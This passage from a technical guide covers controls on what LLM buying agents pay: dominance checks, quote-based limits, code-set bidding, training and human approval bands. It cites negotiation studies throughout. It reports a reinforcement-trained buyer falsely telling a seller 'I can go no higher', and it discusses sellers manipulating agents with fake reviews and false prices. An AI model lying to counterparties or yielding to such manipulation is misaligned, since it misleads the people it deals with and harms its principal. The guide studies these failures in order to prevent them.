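At 1:30, the model tries to accept A's offer. The code blocks the purchase because B offers the same thing for $7 less. C's offer doesn't dominate either of the others, because some buyers would pay more for new headphones. If the principal hasn't said whether refurbished goods are acceptable, the software should ask. To limit these questions, the principal could set a minimum saving, such as $10, below which the agent decides without asking.

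An experiment in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) gives some reason to block offers that are worse than an available alternative, rather than just show the model the comparison and let it choose. A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, chose one of four plans for three groups, knowing that each group could veto its choice. It chose a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it did so in 31, but random choice would have done about as well because two of the four plans benefited everyone. The result suggests that a model can often choose badly even when it sees a useful comparison, though the experiment tested only one model, and plans that benefit everyone are not the same as undominated offers.

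### Why the check doesn't need the seller's cost

The seller's cost is usually private, and without it the buyer can't calculate its surplus share. The dominance check avoids the problem by comparing two prices that the buyer can see. If the headphones are worth b to the buyer, the gain from choosing B over A is:

- (b − $85) − (b − $92) = $7

The value b cancels out, and the check doesn't use the seller's cost. It doesn't need a reference price either, so a reviewer can apply it to real purchases without running negotiations against an honest seller.

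The reviewer should report how often the agent tried to make a dominated deal and how much each one would have cost. The rate should count only decisions where a comparable alternative was available. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases, has a comparable alternative in 200 of them and chooses a dominated offer in 30 of those, the rate is 15%. Dividing by all 1,000 purchases would give 3% and make the agent look much better at comparing offers than it is.

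A hard limit set at the item's worth in effect compares each offer only with not buying. The dominance check also compares each offer with the other offers.

### Where the check fails

**Expired offers.** B's offer has expired by 2:05, so the check that blocked A's $92 offer at 1:30 now allows it. The agent may have let B's offer expire by haggling with A for too long. The software can warn the model before the best offer expires, and a reviewer can compare each purchase with offers that expired shortly before it. The log can also be out of date, so the agent should confirm that the better offer is still available before it turns down the worse one.

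When goods differ in quality, the check can't determine how much a longer warranty or a more reliable seller is worth. Sellers can exploit this by adding a trivial extra to an offer. If seller A includes a free sticker and the code counts it as a benefit, seller B's offer no longer dominates A's. The principal should choose in advance which terms count.

Sellers can also lie about quality. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses advertise fake awards or invented customer reviews. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller models paid those businesses more often. If the log includes such claims, a worse offer can look better than it is. False low prices can also block good offers. If a seller who never delivers offers $60, the code would reject every honest offer above that price. The code should take quality information from independent sources where it can, and count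 only binding offers from sellers the principal would accept.

If only one seller has the item and there is no public list price, the check can still block a bid above the seller's asking price, but it can't compare the bid with rival offers. Many negotiation benchmarks test only this situation. In TERMS-Bench, for example, Zhang and colleagues give each agent one counterpart and set the value of walking away to zero, so agents can't overlook a better offer from someone else.

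Suppose the item from the running example has only one seller, who asks $99. The price is within the limit, no other offer dominates it, and accepting is $1 better than walking away. But the deal is still poor because the price is $19 above the reference price. Both checks allow the purchase because neither compares $99 with a lower price that the seller might have accepted but never offered.

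## How to control the price below the limit

To pay less than a lone seller's $99 asking price, the principal needs a lower limit, an agent that bargains better, or a person who can refuse the deal. The controls below start with the easiest to build, and a builder can combine them.

### Set the limit from an outside quote

In the running example, basing the limit on the rival shop's $85 quote instead of the $150 account balance cuts the slack from $70 to $5. This mainly addresses prices that follow the limit, but it also caps the loss from every other failure.

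A limit at exactly the quoted price is fragile, because a small price rise across the market would block every purchase. The builder can add an allowance:

- limit = the lower of the item's worth and (lowest current quote + allowance)

An extra dollar of allowance costs at most $1,000 over 1,000 purchases, and only if sellers charge the full extra dollar every time. A deal just above $85 is still worth about $15 to a buyer who values the item at $100, so even in the worst case, the buyer recovers the cost if the extra dollar allows about 67 out of 1,000 deals that would otherwise have failed.

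Second-hand goods and custom work often have no independent quote, in which case the item's worth is the best limit available.

Showing the model a market price controls what it pays less reliably than enforcing one. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, every buyer could look up the item's price history, but the weakest kept only 24.3% of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on 11 models using products from an Amazon catalog, each with a public reference price. The stronger models tended to keep a larger share than before, and the weaker ones a smaller share. The reference price may not be the only cause, because the catalog also made the zone of possible agreement much narrower relative to the range of allowed prices.

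No published experiment seems to compare a quote-based limit with a balance-based one against a manipulative seller. Code enforces the cap whatever the seller writes, so no test is needed to show that it holds, but a test would show how many worthwhile deals the lower limit prevents.

### Give the agent a target price

The agent tries to get its target price and walks away if it can't get a price within its limit. The buyer in the running example might have a target of $75 and a limit of $100.

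If the prompt contains only the limit, the model may aim for it. Liu and colleagues saw this in a 30-billion-parameter model before they trained it as a buyer. With a $56 budget for a beauty product listed at $70, the model opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the model went straight to $56 and kept none of the surplus.

Research on people supports using targets. Galinsky, Mussweiler and Medvec (2002), in *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations*, found that negotiators who focused on their target price got better deals than those who focused on the worst price they would accept. But they felt less satisfied with those deals. An agent's dissatisfaction doesn't harm the principal, but a principal who compares every price with an ambitious target may mistake a good deal for a bad one.

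Language models may not respond to targets as people do, and there is little evidence of how they do respond. One buyer prompt in *LLM Rationalis?* gives a target of $225,000 for a house and a limit of $235,000. It also tells the buyer that similar houses are available and that there is no hurry, so the results can't isolate the effect of the target.

A target doesn't make an agent immune to anchoring. Every agent in the experiments by Takenami and colleagues had a target, and anchoring still occurred. A target may reduce the effect, but the experiments had no agents without targets for comparison.

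An agent may also stop bargaining once it reaches its target. With a $75 target, it may accept $75 from a seller who would have gone down to $70. If the target is too low and the agent treats it as a limit, deals fail. A builder can test for both problems by running the same agent with no target and with targets of $65, $75 and $85, keeping the limit at $100 throughout. The builder can then compare the average surplus from each setting, counting failed negotiations as zero.

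### Decide whether to tell the model its limit

If the model is given its limit, it can identify when no deal is possible and walk away. Otherwise, it may spend several rounds agreeing to prices that the code then blocks, and some of those deals will collapse.

The argument against telling the model its limit is that it may reveal the number or bargain from it. Liu and colleagues report that untrained buyers openly leaked their private limits. An instruction to keep the limit secret helps only if the model follows it, but a model can't state a number it has never seen. Even if the limit is withheld, the model can infer from a blocked offer that the limit is below that price, so the error message should reveal nothing more.

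Most of the negotiation experiments discussed here state the limit in the prompt, so they can't show how the same agents would do without knowing it. One compromise is to tell the model a lower working limit, such as $84, and keep the $100 limit in the code. The agent can then truthfully say that it isn't authorized to go above $84, and the software can ask a person to approve a higher price.

### Let code choose the offers

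Ordinary code can also choose every price, leaving the model to write the messages. Xia and colleagues (2024) proposed this method for buyers in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* and called it OG-Narrator. An offer generator chooses each bid, and a language model, the narrator, writes a message to go with it. They reported large gains in deals and profit over models that chose their own bids.

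The bidding schedule addresses rapid concessions by fixing their pace. The code must also decide which offers to accept. Otherwise, the model can follow the schedule and then accept a price far above its next planned bid. A simple rule is to accept the seller's price if it is no higher than the next planned bid.

The schedule also never reads the seller's messages, so their wording can't affect the bids or reduce the buyer's share of the surplus. In the simulator built by Zhang and colleagues, the tone of the counterpart's messages never changes its price, but it can reflect how tough or flexible the counterpart is. All 13 language-model agents kept less of the surplus when the tone was informative than when it was muted, even though the information could have helped them bargain. The difference ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, or $0.36 to $2.52 on the $40 surplus in the running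 example, and was statistically clear for nine of the models.

A fixed bidding schedule can still make the price depend on the limit. Suppose the code makes six bids, rising in equal steps from 50% to 100% of the limit. With a $100 limit, the bids are $50, $60, $70, $80, $90 and $100. With a $150 limit, the first three are $75, $90 and $105, and the third is already more than the item is worth. A seller who takes the first bid of at least $80 gets $80 in the first case and $90 in the second. Basing the schedule on an outside quote or a target price avoids this dependence.

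Simple schedules have also done badly in tests. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), an earlier paper from the AgoraBench research, found that OG-Narrator often did worse than an ordinary prompt to reason before each action. Its rigid bids prolonged negotiations, many of which failed when the seller was impatient or the buyer's budget was far above the seller's cost. In TERMS-Bench, which tested newer models, schedules with a constant concession rate earned 31% to 43% of what the near-ideal strategy earned, while 12 of the 13 language models earned 57% to 77%.

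These results are evidence against simple schedules but not against code in general. The near-ideal strategy in TERMS-Bench is a program, and it beat every language model on average. However, it uses information about how the simulated counterparts choose their prices, which a builder can't have about real sellers.

A builder can make the code more flexible without returning control of the price to the model. *FishBargain* (2025) describes an agent for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. For each counteroffer, its code sets a range using the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price, then picks a random price from that range. This makes the next price harder to predict, but a buyer may still be able to lower the price with very low bids, because the range depends on the buyer's latest offer.

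Published tests of prices set by code against hostile counterparts include TERMS-Bench and the freight-negotiation study mentioned earlier. Even when code sets the price, the messages still need checking, because the narrator can reveal the next bid or promise something the principal didn't authorize.

If both sides use structured offers, a builder can remove free text. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, removing it lowered the agreement rate from 98.9% to 96.4%. The effect on price depended on the model. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, but five of the nine models showed no detectable change. Agents that exchange only numbers can't leak a budget in conversation, but they also can't ask about the item's condition or delivery date.

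### Train the agent to bargain

A builder who can change the model's weights can train it to get better prices. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their 30-billion-parameter buyer against a seller played by a copy of the same base model. The buyer tried many negotiations, and training strengthened the behavior that earned high rewards.

The buyer's behavior went through four phases. It first learned to open much lower, then opened so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. Next it raised its opening bids enough to keep sellers talking. Finally it lowered them again and used more persuasive arguments, while still closing about 90% of deals. Stopping training during the second phase would have produced a buyer that looked tough but closed few deals.

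The table shows the average reward, which counts failed negotiations as zero and budget or format violations as −1.

| Seller | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Refuses nearly all offers | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −0.274 | 0.408 | 0.182 |

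On completed deals with the ordinary seller, the trained buyer kept 84% of the surplus and GPT-5.4 kept 44%. For the item in the running example, those shares mean prices of $66.46 and $82.48. The trained buyer also did better than GPT-5.4 when the seller was GPT-5.4, which it had not trained against, but it closed only 75% of those deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91.4% as the buyer. For this last test, the paper gives 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus on completed deals. Those figures don't quite fit together, because a quarter of the deals failed, but the trained buyer comes out ahead whichever one is wrong.

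The trained buyer bargained better in these results, but it wasn't clearly better at resisting manipulation. On a $40 surplus, begging cost it $2.86 (a 0.071 drop in reward) and cost GPT-5.4 only $0.88 (0.022). Insults cost them almost the same amount, $10.70 for the trained buyer and $11.04 for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer still earned more in every row because its reward was much higher to begin with. The three hostile sellers relied on emotional pressure and stubbornness, so the test doesn't show how the buyer would handle an invented rival bid or instructions hidden in a product description.

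Training for surplus can also teach the agent to mislead. In one negotiation over the same beauty product, the trained buyer bid $10, $25 and then $30, and told the seller "I can go no higher," although its budget was $56. The seller accepted $30. The reward penalized bids above the budget but not false statements, so a builder who wants an honest negotiator has to add a separate requirement for honesty.

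### Why two training experiments disagree

Bergemann and colleagues got much weaker results from reinforcement learning. They first trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then trained them with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. After each stage, they tested all eight combinations of model, role (buyer or seller) and opponent (GPT-4.1 or o3-mini).

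Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most combinations but lowered the deal rate in six. Reinforcement learning then brought the deal rates back up, but the surplus shares fell to about where they had started. Most final results were within two percentage points of the untrained models.

A negotiator can keep more of the surplus on the deals it closes and still do worse overall if it closes fewer of them. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter seller closed 97.3% of feasible deals with GPT-4.1 and kept 39.4% of the surplus on them, or 38.3% with failed deals counted as zero. After imitation training, it closed 49.3%. It would have needed 78% of the surplus on those deals to do as well as before, but trained sellers kept no more than 68% in any price group. Imitation seems to have helped most where the model had been weakest. When the smaller model was the buyer against GPT-4.1,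 its surplus share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% and its deal rate from 53.5% to 69.8%, so its average share, with failed deals counted as zero, rose from 12.0% to 28.5%.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the lost surplus to the reward. It gave no surplus points for walking away and positive points for almost any profitable deal, so the model learned to close deals. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also gave zero reward for walking away, and their buyer learned to bargain hard.

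The two experiments differed in several other ways. Liu and colleagues used a larger model, an easier seller and a −1 penalty for exceeding the budget. In the other experiment, up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from using the tools correctly and making consistent offers, and accepting a bad deal earned no fewer surplus points than walking away. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so a builder can't assume that adding reinforcement learning will improve prices.

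Trained models still need the hard limit. When no mutually beneficial deal existed, the 8-billion-parameter seller sold to o3-mini at a loss in 4.0% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. These tests used ordinary opponents, so they don't measure how the trained models respond to manipulation.

### Instruct the agent to bargain better

Changing the prompt is cheaper than training and works with models whose weights the builder can't access. Oh and colleagues have the buyer reason about the seller's likely cost before it replies. The earlier version of their method beat OG-Narrator and the ordinary reasoning prompt with all five buyer models they tested. They also used it in a deceptive scenario with GPT-4o buying from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but examined the buyer's reasoning in only ten conversations.

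Better estimates may help newer models less. Zhang and colleagues gave agents the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden traits, including its reservation price, given all of the counterpart's actions so far. This closed only 1% of the gap to the near-ideal strategy for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. These agents seem to have more trouble choosing good offers than estimating what the other side will accept.

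Another instruction states how much value a deal loses with delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The prompt gave each side a patience value. At 0.9, a deal loses 10% of its value with each extra round, and at 0.4 it loses 60%. When the buyer had 0.9 and the seller 0.4, buyers kept 70.9% of the surplus. With the values reversed, they kept 40.2%.

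According to the paper, prompted patience was the strongest driver of how the two sides divided the surplus, but it accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the buyer's share. All the factors in the experiment together explained 15.4%, and patience was responsible for 90% of that. Both sides in the experiment also knew each other's values. A builder can tell a buying agent that it is in no hurry, but can't make the seller impatient or convince the seller that the buyer will wait.

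A more useful comparison for a builder is one where only one side's patience changes and the other's stays at 0.9. When each round of delay reduced the deal's value to the principal by 10%, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated the principal's true patience. As buyers, five of the nine did better if the prompt made them less patient than the principal. The researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Still, a builder should test an instruction to be patient before relying on it, especially for a buyer.

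Instructions to be patient address quick concessions and early acceptance, but they were not tested in these negotiations against a seller that lied or deliberately applied pressure. A false deadline is an obvious risk because it gives a patient agent a reason to hurry.

### Send high prices to a person

An approval band adds a second threshold below the hard limit. In the running example, the software could accept any price up to $84 automatically, send prices above $84 and up to $100 to a person for approval, and block anything higher. This can catch an expensive deal whether it results from early acceptance, anchoring, manipulation or something else.

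Whether the band is worth its cost depends on how many deals need review and how well the reviewer decides. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 purchases of the $100 item under these assumptions:

- In 700 purchases, the price is at or below $84, with an average of $80.
- In the other 300, the agent has negotiated a price of $92.
- Half of those 300 sellers would come down to $84 if the buyer refused $92. The other half would walk away.
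- Each review takes two minutes and costs $2.

The reviewer handles 300 cases, which takes ten hours and costs $600. Suppose the reviewer sends 150 of them back with an instruction to pay no more than $84. If the sellers in 125 of these cases lower their price, the buyer saves $8 on each deal, or $1,000 in total. The other 25 deals fail, and the buyer loses the $8 it would have gained on each, or $200 in total. The table compares this with other ways of handling the 300 deals.

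| Control | Reviews | Savings | Lost deals | Cost of lost deals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every price up to $100 | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hard limit of $84 | 0 | $1,200 | 150 | $1,200 | $0 |
| Review with good information | 300 | $1,000 | 25 | $200 | $200 |
| Review by guesswork | 300 | $600 | 75 | $600 | −$600 |

The band gains just $200, and only because the reviewer can usually tell which sellers will lower their prices. A reviewer who approves everything also loses $600. If all the prices were ten times higher and reviews still cost $2 each, the net gain would be $7,400. Human review therefore makes more sense for expensive purchases than for cheap ones.

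Delay can also turn the gain into a loss. If 10% of the 300 offers expired before the reviewer answered, the band would lose $120 instead of gaining $200. A seller could cause this deliberately by setting short deadlines.

A seller who learns the automatic threshold can aim for it. If sellers raised the average price of the 700 automatic purchases from $80 to $84, the principal would lose $2,800, far more than the reviews save. The model therefore shouldn't know the threshold unless the builder is deliberately using it as a working limit. Reviewing a small random sample of purchases below $84 would also help reveal prices rising toward it.

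The reviewer needs to see the full offer history and independent prices. A summary written by the agent may repeat the seller's false claims, and the reviewer may then approve the deal because of the same claims that misled the agent. No published trial seems to have tested an approval band for negotiated prices against a manipulating seller. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* left out approval rules and human sign-off so that the results would reflect the models' own behavior.

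### Collect rival quotes before bargaining

Rival quotes give a reviewer better information, and they also help the agent before anyone reviews the deal. The dominance check can compare only offers that have already arrived, so the system also needs a way to find others.

Agents don't seem to search well unless the builder makes them. In the simulated market run by Bansal and colleagues, buyers often took the first proposal. In Liu and colleagues' multi-buyer experiments, general-purpose models acting as sellers tended to concentrate on the current highest bidder, so they missed other buyers with larger budgets. Software can prevent this by requesting a set number of quotes and not letting the agent accept any offer until they arrive or a deadline passes.

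The benefit of each extra quote shrinks quickly. Suppose sellers' quotes for the same item are spread evenly between $80 and $100 and don't depend on one another. The average lowest of n quotes is then $80 + $20/(n + 1):

| Quotes | Average lowest quote | Saving from the last quote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.00 | none |
| 2 | $86.67 | $3.33 |
| 3 | $85.00 | $1.67 |
| 4 | $84.00 | $1.00 |
| 5 | $83.33 | $0.67 |

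If each request costs $1.50 in fees and waiting time, the builder should stop at three requests. Even a weak negotiator gets the saving, because it doesn't depend on bargaining skill. A stronger one can also tell the seller about a real competing offer.

Using the lowest quote offers some protection against manipulation, because a false high quote can't raise the lowest one as long as at least one honest seller is in the set. But if the manipulating seller controls the shops behind two of the three quotes, the buyer has only one independent quote, and the average is $90 again. The software should therefore check who owns the shops as well as count the quotes. As with the dominance check, only binding quotes from acceptable sellers should count.

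The published experiments don't measure how much this routine saves when some sellers lie. Bansal and colleagues tested fake awards and reviews, but did not compare agents that had to collect several quotes with agents that could buy at once. A tester could run that comparison with three honest sellers, then replace one or two with sellers that post false prices, recording the final price and the number of failed purchases in both cases.
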